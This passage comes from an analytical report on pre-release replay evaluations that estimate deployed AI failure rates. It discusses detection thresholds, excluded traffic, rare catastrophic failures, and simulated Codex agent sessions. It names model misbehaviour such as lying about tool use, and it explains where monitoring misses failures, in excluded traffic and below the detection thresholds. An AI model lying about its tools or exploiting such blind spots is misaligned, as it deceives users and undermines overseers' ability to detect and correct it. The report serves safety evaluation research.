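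An evaluator who knew how long current conversations are could correct part of the mismatch by giving WildChat's longer conversations more weight and its greetings less. But long sessions with tools would still be either missing from the sample or given enormous weights. Sheahan and Carroll did not reweight their random sample.

### Traffic that the replay leaves out

The main study excluded temporary chats and users who had not agreed to share their data, as well as attached files and business, API and coding-agent traffic. The researchers applied the same filter when they measured the real rates, so their comparison can't reveal errors in the excluded traffic. If a developer left out sessions with attached files both when forecasting the invented assistant's failure rate and when checking it after release, both rates would be about 0.00095, whether the omitted sessions fail 0% or 5% of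 the time.

Even within the traffic they kept, the researchers cannot reliably detect very rare failures. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They had registered a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or 20 in 700,000. This assumed that the search would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, the chance for each had to be below 0.5%, which requires an expected count of about 20.

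The threshold applies to the search after release. By the same rule, a replay of 200,000 conversations before release could detect only new kinds of failure with rates above 0.01%. For a known kind of failure, OpenAI says the lowest rate it can measure is about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time.

The threshold also doesn't cover excluded traffic. If one in 100 of the assistant's sessions with attached files failed in a new way, those failures would make up 0.02% of all uses, seven times the threshold, but a search that skipped those sessions would miss them.

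Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. At that rate, nine in ten replays of a million conversations would contain no such failure, the same odds as for long-session failures in the invented example. The researchers suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, but say this wouldn't be enough for failures that come with new abilities, because users in old conversations may never have asked the model to use them.

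A model that can suddenly work unattended for hours will attract requests that no earlier log contains, which violates positivity. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method still works after such a jump in abilities. The study also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't capture how users adapt to a new model over several turns, although preliminary experiments with more turns brought no meaningful improvement.

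OpenAI extended the method to coding agents, using about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used its coding agent, Codex. Another model simulated the tools, with access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of past tool responses. When a judge model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

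This adds tool-using sessions to the test, but only those of OpenAI's own staff. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI treats such results as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose traffic differs. OpenAI was still using the method in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

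### The missing test of reweighting

A brief search found no published study that reweighted a safety evaluation and then compared the result with the actual failure rate after release, although one may exist. In the closest studies, Reichherzer and colleagues compared weighted estimates with direct counts for answers to a fixed set of coding tasks, where traffic did not change, and Zhang and colleagues proposed a weighted deployment score for benchmarks but did not test it on a deployment.

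OpenAI already has most of what such a test would need. It could sort GPT-5.2's replayed conversations into contexts, weight them to match GPT-5.4's traffic, and compare the weighted failure rate with the one it got by replaying GPT-5.4's traffic. Both rates come from the same simulated environment, so any gap between them would be due to missing contexts, different failure rates within a context, or chance.

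Random variation would limit the test to the more common failures. A category with a rate of 2 per 100,000 has about four failures in 200,000 replies, so the estimate is uncertain by about 50% even before weighting. For lying about tools, with roughly 400 failures, the uncertainty is about 5%, small enough to see whether the weights had removed a 1.5-fold error. The test would also show only how well the weights work when the new traffic is already known. Before release, the developer would have to forecast the new traffic shares, and any error would carry over into the weights.
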